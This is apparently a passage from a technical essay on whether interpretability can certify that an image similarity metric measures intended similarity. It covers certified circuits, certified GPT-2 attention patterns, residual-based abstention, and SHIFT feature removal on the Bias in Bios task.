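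Fixing the removed parts at zero is somewhat arbitrary, because they may never all be zero in normal use. In a second set of proofs, the removed parts could take any values that some picture in the region would give them. This resembles the worst-case ablation that Gross and colleagues used, except that the region limits how bad the worst case can be. On the small photographs, only 46.4% of the circuits found by setting the removed parts to zero passed this test. Finding a circuit that provably passes took about 90 minutes.

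A metric would suit the side-by-side method well. The builders could run d next to a simplified metric d̃ and use the verifier to find a limit on |d − d̃|. This is the first of the two limits that a proof about a metric needs, here for one region rather than all of S. But the networks in these experiments are small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models. The proof also doesn't show what the filters in a circuit respond to. Somebody still has to find that out, although a circuit of 19 filters is easier to study than a whole network.

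### Certified attention patterns

Larger networks can be certified if the claim is narrower. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies which words the attention heads of language models attend to. Earlier researchers had described two heads in the first layer of GPT-2, 0.1 and 0.10, as both attending from the second appearance of a word to its first. Zhang, Huang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences that repeat a name. For each one, they tried to prove that the word receiving the most attention stays the same when every number in every word's embedding can change by up to ε.

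The proof uses the difference between two attention scores, which is mostly quadratic in the changes because each score is a dot product. Suppose a rival word's score minus the leader's is −0.5 + 0.3α + 0.1α², where α can be anything from −1 to 1. The second and third terms add at most 0.4, so the difference stays below zero and the leader keeps the higher score. The real formula has thousands of such variables, plus an allowance for a step that rescales the embeddings.

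At ε = 0.0005, the proof succeeded for head 0.10 on all 60 sentences and for head 0.1 on one (1.7%). At 0.001 the figures were 95% and 0%, and at 0.002 both were 0%. The paper describes the difference as invisible to ordinary inspection, which is too strong. Without any change to the embeddings, head 0.10 played its published role in all 60 sentences but head 0.1 did so in only 36. Ordinary inspection would therefore have raised doubts about head 0.1, though it would have shown a smaller difference between the heads.

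These changes are tiny. In BERT-tiny, a smaller model the researchers also studied, swapping one word changes at least one number in the embedding by at least 0.030. An ε of 0.002 is at most 7% of that change, so a region of that size contains no other sentence. The researchers report this measurement only for BERT-tiny, so it is less clear how the radii compare with a one-word change in GPT-2.

They also tried a more varied region, made up of five paraphrases of a sentence and the blends between them. BERT-tiny's two heads had looked equally stable with the small ε, but one was usually more stable on the paraphrases. Someone studying a metric could similarly define a region as all the blends between a photograph and its watermarked copy. This would cover a visible change, but only for a watermark chosen in advance.

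The proofs get weaker with depth. The table shows the percentage of cases in GPT-2 where the most-attended word provably stays the same at ε = 0.001, and the percentage where attacks failed to change it.

| Layer | Proof succeeded | Attacks failed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| Second | 47.9 | 78.1 |
| Third | 27.1 | 62.5 |

GPT-2 has 12 layers, and the figures for the third layer come from a single text. A text takes about five seconds in the first layer. It takes about 45 minutes in the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which is nearly three times the size of GPT-2. In that layer, at half the ε, the proof succeeds in 41.1% of cases, while attacks fail in 90.9%.

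Beyond the first layer, the method's results are also not strictly proven. The method replaces the earlier layers with a straight-line approximation and adds an allowance for the error. The allowance should cover the largest error anywhere in the region, but the researchers estimate it from 30 sampled points and multiply by a safety factor. When they checked GPT-2's final output using a similar sampled allowance and a factor of 1.5, attacks overturned two of the certified results. Raising the factor to 2 removed these failures but lowered the share of certified outputs at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

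Zhang, Huang and colleagues have a formula that limits the error without sampling. On a small test network, their estimates were at most 1.33% of that limit, which they find reassuring. This seems backwards to me, because a true proof would have to use the limit, which is at least 75 times larger than their estimates, and far fewer cases would pass.

Some first-layer results are also puzzling. For a related property, whether the most-attended word keeps at least a fifth of the attention, the method certified 85.4% of cases at ε = 0.005, while attacks failed in only 44.8%. An attack cannot succeed against a correct certificate, so either the table or many of these certificates must be wrong. The paper reports elsewhere that no attack contradicted a certificate. The first-layer GPT-2 results for the most-attended word show no such conflict.

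Stability isn't always desirable, either. In a two-head toy model that had to find a marked word, the head with steadier attention was less useful, because the task required attention that moves with the input. Removing it left the model fully accurate under attack, while removing the other head lowered accuracy to 90%. A metric's "watermark detector" could likewise be certified as stable because it hardly responds to anything.

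### Accepting a distance only when the residuals are small

A certificate around known photographs doesn't reach a photograph that arrives tomorrow. But a program can measure some things about tomorrow's photograph when it arrives, including its residual, the part of its embedding that the labelled features leave unexplained. The true distance and the explained distance differ by at most ‖r(x)‖ + ‖r(y)‖, as shown earlier. This suggests a rule: choose a limit ρ, accept a distance only if both residuals are no longer than ρ, and otherwise abstain. For every accepted pair,

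|‖f(x) − f(y)‖ − ‖g(x) − g(y)‖| ≤ 2ρ.

The guarantee follows from the bound alone, with no assumption about where the pictures came from. S is now the set of pairs that pass the check, so nobody has to define "photograph" in terms of pixels. S can also include pairs of pictures unlike any that the inspector studied.

The rule saves work because it checks each picture once, instead of computing and comparing the true and explained distances for every pair. A collection of a million pictures has about 500 billion pairs, but a million residuals are enough to cover every pair among the accepted pictures. For accepted pictures x, y and z, if the explained distances from x to y and from x to z differ by more than 4ρ, the true distances are in the same order.

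Many certified systems abstain on some inputs. LipSim does so when an embedding is too short. *COMPLEX* (2026), which classifies data by mathematical summaries of their shape, ranks its answers by certified margin so that a user can keep only the safest. The guarantee again comes with lower accuracy, since the certified classifier is right 73.4% of the time, compared with 91.2% for one without a certificate.

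For a metric, such a guarantee would probably mean abstaining often. In the earlier example, where the labelled features explained 90% of each embedding's squared length, a program that kept the error within 0.1 would reject every picture. Accepting such pictures would require a ρ of about 0.32, which would make the limit on the error too loose to be of much use.

Wrong labels are a harder problem. In the earlier example of night photographs, the network that added glare to its "shape" direction left no residual, so the rule would accept a distance that is wrong by 1. To rule out a divergence, the inspector would also need the earlier limit b on how far the explained distance is from the intended one, and residuals contain no information about b. A generator that searches for the metric's mistakes would also be pushed toward pictures with small residuals, since the rule would accept only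 those.

Residuals might still be a useful warning sign in practice. Builders could test this by collecting triplets of an unfamiliar kind, asking people to judge them, and checking whether residuals are larger when the metric is wrong than when it is right. Mixed results seem likely. Some familiar kinds of picture may be hard for any dictionary to reconstruct, as some passages of text were for the dictionaries Engels and colleagues studied, and would cause false alarms. An unfamiliar watermark may also leave hardly any residual if it activates existing features for text or logos.

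## Judging the features when the intended metric cannot be stated

Suppose an inspector knows every feature a metric uses and the exact weight of each, and has proved that her description holds for every pair in S. Someone still has to judge whether the builders want these features and weights, which is the fifth premise. The proofs about small networks avoided this problem because a computer could work out the right answer for any input, which nobody can do for similarity.

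### Right features with a wrong weight

Suppose the builders want shape and size to count equally, but training has produced a metric that gives size a tenth of the weight:

d*(x, y) = |Δshape| + |Δsize|

d(x, y) = |Δshape| + 0.1|Δsize|

The error is 0.9|Δsize|. If no two observed inputs differ in size by more than 0.1, the error on observed pairs is at most 0.09. For two inputs whose sizes differ by 10, the error is 9.

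Asking people for comparisons instead of distances would not help much. On the observed inputs, d and d* can rank two candidates differently only if their intended distances from the reference are less than 0.09 apart, and people would find most of those comparisons too close to judge. Fu and colleagues dropped any DreamSim triplet on which votes disagreed. A filter like that would discard most of the comparisons that could reveal the wrong weight. On other inputs, d's ranking can be badly wrong. If y differs from x by 2 in shape and z differs from x by 10 in size, the intended distances are 2 and 10, but d gives 2 and 1 and ranks z as closer.

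The inspector can read the 0.1 in the formula, but she has no standard that shows it is wrong. A weight of 5 on the watermark was clearly a fault because the right weight was zero. Here the right weight is positive, but nobody has written it down. Even calling 0.1 "small" means little, because the same metric has a weight of 1 if she measures size in units ten times as large.

She can still ask the builders to check the weight, though. This metric treats a size difference of 10 as equal to a shape difference of 1, and the builders could make pictures with those differences and judge whether they are equal. If they say that a size difference of 10 matters more than a shape difference of 2, the weight has to be above 0.2, so 0.1 is wrong. If they say it matters more than a shape difference of 9 but less than one of 11, the weight is between 0.9 and 1.1. Setting it to 1 would then keep the error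 below 1 for sizes that differ by 10.

Inspection helps here by showing the builders which pictures to make. But the answer carries over to other sizes only if the intended weight is the same at every size. People may care a lot about the difference between a small car and a van, and hardly at all about the same difference between two enormous lorries. Each answer is also a judgement about an outcome, and the builders turned to inspection because they can't collect such judgements for every kind of input. A real network also has far more weights. Anyone can read the channel weights in LPIPS, but it is hard to say how much an unnamed filter should count.

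### Judging features instead of outcomes

People may be able to judge a feature even when they can't judge an outcome, as Samuel Marks argues in a 2024 post, *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*. The post considers two classifiers that give the same answers on every input in some set, although only one reaches them in the intended way. (Metrics A and B were in the same position on unmarked inputs.) The task is to work out which classifier will be more accurate on a wider range of inputs, without any labelled example on which they disagree. Marks suggests judging what happens inside the classifiers, since their outputs can't be used to choose between them.

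Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a method called SHIFT, in which a person reads through the features behind a classifier's answers and removes the irrelevant ones. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels could not show whether the classifier should learn profession or gender. It mostly learned gender. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession 61.9%.

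The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model for which the researchers had trained sparse autoencoders. Using only the biased biographies, they estimated how much the classifier depended on each dictionary feature and kept the 67 that mattered most. For each of these features, they then looked at passages of ordinary text where it fired strongly and at the words whose probability it affected most. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Many of these related to gender, such as features that promote words associated with women. The researchers set all 55 to zero to get a new classifier, which they could also retrain on the same biased biographies.

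The table gives results on the balanced test set, in percent. The last column is the lowest accuracy on profession among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
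| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

People chose features as well as a method that used the balanced labels, and their choices gave better results for the worst group. Retraining on biased data did not bring back the reliance on gender, though it could have. Selection by people required features they could understand. The researchers gave up on a version that used single neurons because they could make sense of almost none of them.

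The team later repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model. They judged 43 of its 46 most important features irrelevant, but removing those only raised the match with profession from 67.7% to 76.0%. Retraining then brought it to 95.0%, the same as training on balanced labels. Removing 43 random features had almost no effect.

These results give some support to the fifth premise, because people who could see the features knew which ones they wanted even though no training label distinguished profession from gender.

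However, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the task may have been too easy. Ten of the 55 features came from the start of the language model, before it combines information from different words. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy on profession, compared with 84% for removing the other 45. Classifiers could also be trained without a dictionary, by first deleting pronouns and titles that reveal gender from the biased biographies. This gave 93.7% accuracy at an early layer, but only 86.5% at the layer that Marks and colleagues had used. The post concludes that the biographies are a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method.

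Someone has to suspect gender before deleting the gendered words, while SHIFT could in principle reveal a cue nobody had suspected. But the researchers had built the dataset around gender, so they already knew the cue. A stronger test would hide the cue from the people who judge the features, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their planted tags and stripes.

Most later versions of the test have moved away from human judgement. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge the features, and added a dataset of product reviews. The method again reduced the classifiers' bias, but Claude's ratings agreed only moderately with the researchers' own. Even after the researchers adjusted their instructions using 60 hand-labelled examples, agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession,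 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores with and without Claude's judgements were closely correlated (0.81), so the judging step probably made little difference to which dictionaries scored best.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) and *SAEBench* (2025) drop the judge and choose the features using labels for the unwanted cue. Their tests usefully measure whether a dictionary separates two concepts that researchers already know about, but they omit the judging step, which is the one that matters here. The resulting score may also be a poor measure of dictionaries. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that the *SAEBench* version of the score, at its usual setting, fell during training for two of four dictionaries, as though training had made them worse. The basic result on the biographies has held up better. *Scalable Circuit Learning for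 Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) finds the features in a different way and reports similar accuracy on profession, with the match to gender still near 50%.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted concepts during training rather than afterwards, so that training can't build on them. The critics of the biography test consider it one of the follow-ups with promising results on more complex data, though they still find the settings fairly artificial. The builders of a similarity metric could remove a watermark direction before tuning on triplets, but they would first have to recognise the direction and decide that it shouldn't count. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) avoids that decision by comparing a language model before and after a round of training that made it misbehave, then blocking the features responsible. This requires an example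 of the misbehaviour, which the builders of a metric don't have if nobody has seen the divergence yet.

### Features that people know only from examples

People judged SHIFT's features mainly by looking at inputs that activated them, so their judgements also rest on known inputs. Marks raises this objection too, and grants in the post that, without better tools, features may be no easier to understand than the network's behaviour.

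A reader of the post suggested that SHIFT had worked because the ordinary text used to interpret the features contains male nurses and female professors. Marks replied that the biased biographies would probably have been enough, since anyone can recognise a feature that fires only on female pronouns. Those biographies could not have ruled out a feature that fires on female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but Marks calls this "a bit of a crazy hypothesis". Someone deciding whether to use a classifier could reasonably ignore that possibility, but a certificate has to exclude it.

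Marks gives a much less far-fetched example, a network that classifies statements as true or false, and asks how anyone would distinguish a feature for "true" from one for "true according to smart humans". Both features fire on the same statements wherever people can check the answer, and Marks expects SHIFT to fail completely in this case.

In photographs taken from a fixed distance, for example, an object's real size and the share of the picture it fills rise and fall together. An inspector who sees a feature rise with both could label it "size" and approve it. If the feature actually measures the share of the picture, a close-up of a toy car would then count as a large object. The inspector could learn from the weights exactly how the network calculates the feature, but to know which property it measures in close-ups, she would also have to connect that calculation to real objects.

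Some evidence also suggests that features from a labelled dictionary are not especially reliable on new inputs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares classifiers built on a single dictionary feature with ordinary linear classifiers on test data that differ from the training data, such as text in another language or text with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. The single-feature classifiers often did worse.

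Marks suggests trying to understand a feature from its role in the network, such as which other features it interacts with, instead of relying on examples. Marks also suggests looking for problems where the features are much easier to judge than the outcomes. Marks's example is a classifier that should report whether a vault is secure but instead relies on what the vault's cameras show. It may be impossible to tell from its answers that something is wrong, but a feature that represents the cameras would be a clear warning.

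Similarly, a metric for the shape of trucks has no obvious need for a feature that detects printed text, such as a logo, so people can reject that feature without knowing the right distance between any two trucks. They can't reject a weight of 0.1 on size this way, because size is supposed to count.

### What builders can state without the intended metric

Builders who can't write down d* can still list properties that it ought to have. For the metric with shape and size, they might require the following:

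- Invariance: moving the object to another part of the picture changes no distance.
- Symmetry: d(x, y) = d(y, x).
- Limited sensitivity: changing the shape or size of one input by t changes its distance to any other input by at most t.
- Accepted orderings: if z differs from x at least as much as y does in both shape and size, and more in one of them, then z is further from x.

The metric with the wrong weight satisfies all four. Its formula doesn't include position, so moving the object has no effect. Absolute differences are the same in both directions. Changing the size by t changes a distance by at most 0.1t, and changing the shape by t changes it by at most t. Both weights are positive, so a larger difference in either property always increases the distance. An inspector could prove every item on the list for all inputs, and the metric would still be wrong by 9 whenever the shapes match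 and the sizes differ by 10.

The metric |Δshape| + w|Δsize| satisfies the whole list for any w above 0 and up to 1, so 0.1 is only one of many weights that pass. The builders could narrow the range by requiring a minimum sensitivity, for instance that a size difference of 10 must add at least 5 to the distance. That would exclude every w below 0.5, but somebody has to choose the 5, which means deciding part of d*. The builders' earlier comparisons between shape and size narrow the range in the same way and raise the same difficulty. The properties that are easiest to agree on hold for nearly every reasonable metric, so they do little to identify the right one.

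For example, LipSim's distance is symmetric and has a proven limit on sensitivity, but it still gets some of DreamSim's triplets wrong.

Such properties are more useful for finding faults. Even without a complete definition of similarity, we can see that CSIM was wrong to penalise a slight rotation more than inverted colours.

### Ruling out a cue and confirming the meaning

The negative claim that the metric does not use watermarks concerns one cue and has a fixed standard: adding a watermark should change no distance by more than a small tolerance. The positive claim that the metric measures what we mean by similarity covers every feature, every weight and every way features combine, and the standard for all of them is d*.

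The negative claim still depends on somebody's intentions. Texture might be a spurious cue in a metric for animal shapes but a legitimate one in a metric for aerial photographs, where fields and housing look like textures. A network can even use the same concept in both wanted and unwanted ways. Shan and Mueller (2025) removed dictionary features from the language model Gemma-2-9B to weaken stereotypes that link professions to race and gender, while keeping the model's ability to recognise demographic groups from names. A different way of choosing features worked best for stereotypes about education. An inspector who labels a feature "gender" would therefore need to know what the network uses it for before deciding whether to remove it. But the inspector is deciding only whether something should count at all, and people can often agree on that without agreeing on how much everything else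 should count.

Proving that a metric ignores many irrelevant features doesn't prove that it measures the intended similarity. An inspector could prove that a metric ignores watermarks, borders, backgrounds and position, but the metric could still combine shape and size in any way, or ignore them too.

SHIFT has the same limitation. People chose which 55 features to remove, but the classifier's training on biased biographies set the weights of the 12 that remained. Those weights were good enough to tell professors from nurses, because many different weightings put a biography on the right side of the threshold. A metric, however, has to return an amount, and changing the weight of size relative to shape changes that amount for every pair whose sizes differ.

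Negative claims can still extend judgements that people have already made, as in the earlier argument about texture. If the distance for a pair is right, it stays nearly right when someone adds a watermark that the metric provably ignores, as its builders want. But this works only if the original distance is right. For two objects that differ only in size, by 10, the error is 9 and nobody knows it, so proving that the metric ignores watermarks would only show that the distance is about as wrong with the watermark as without it.
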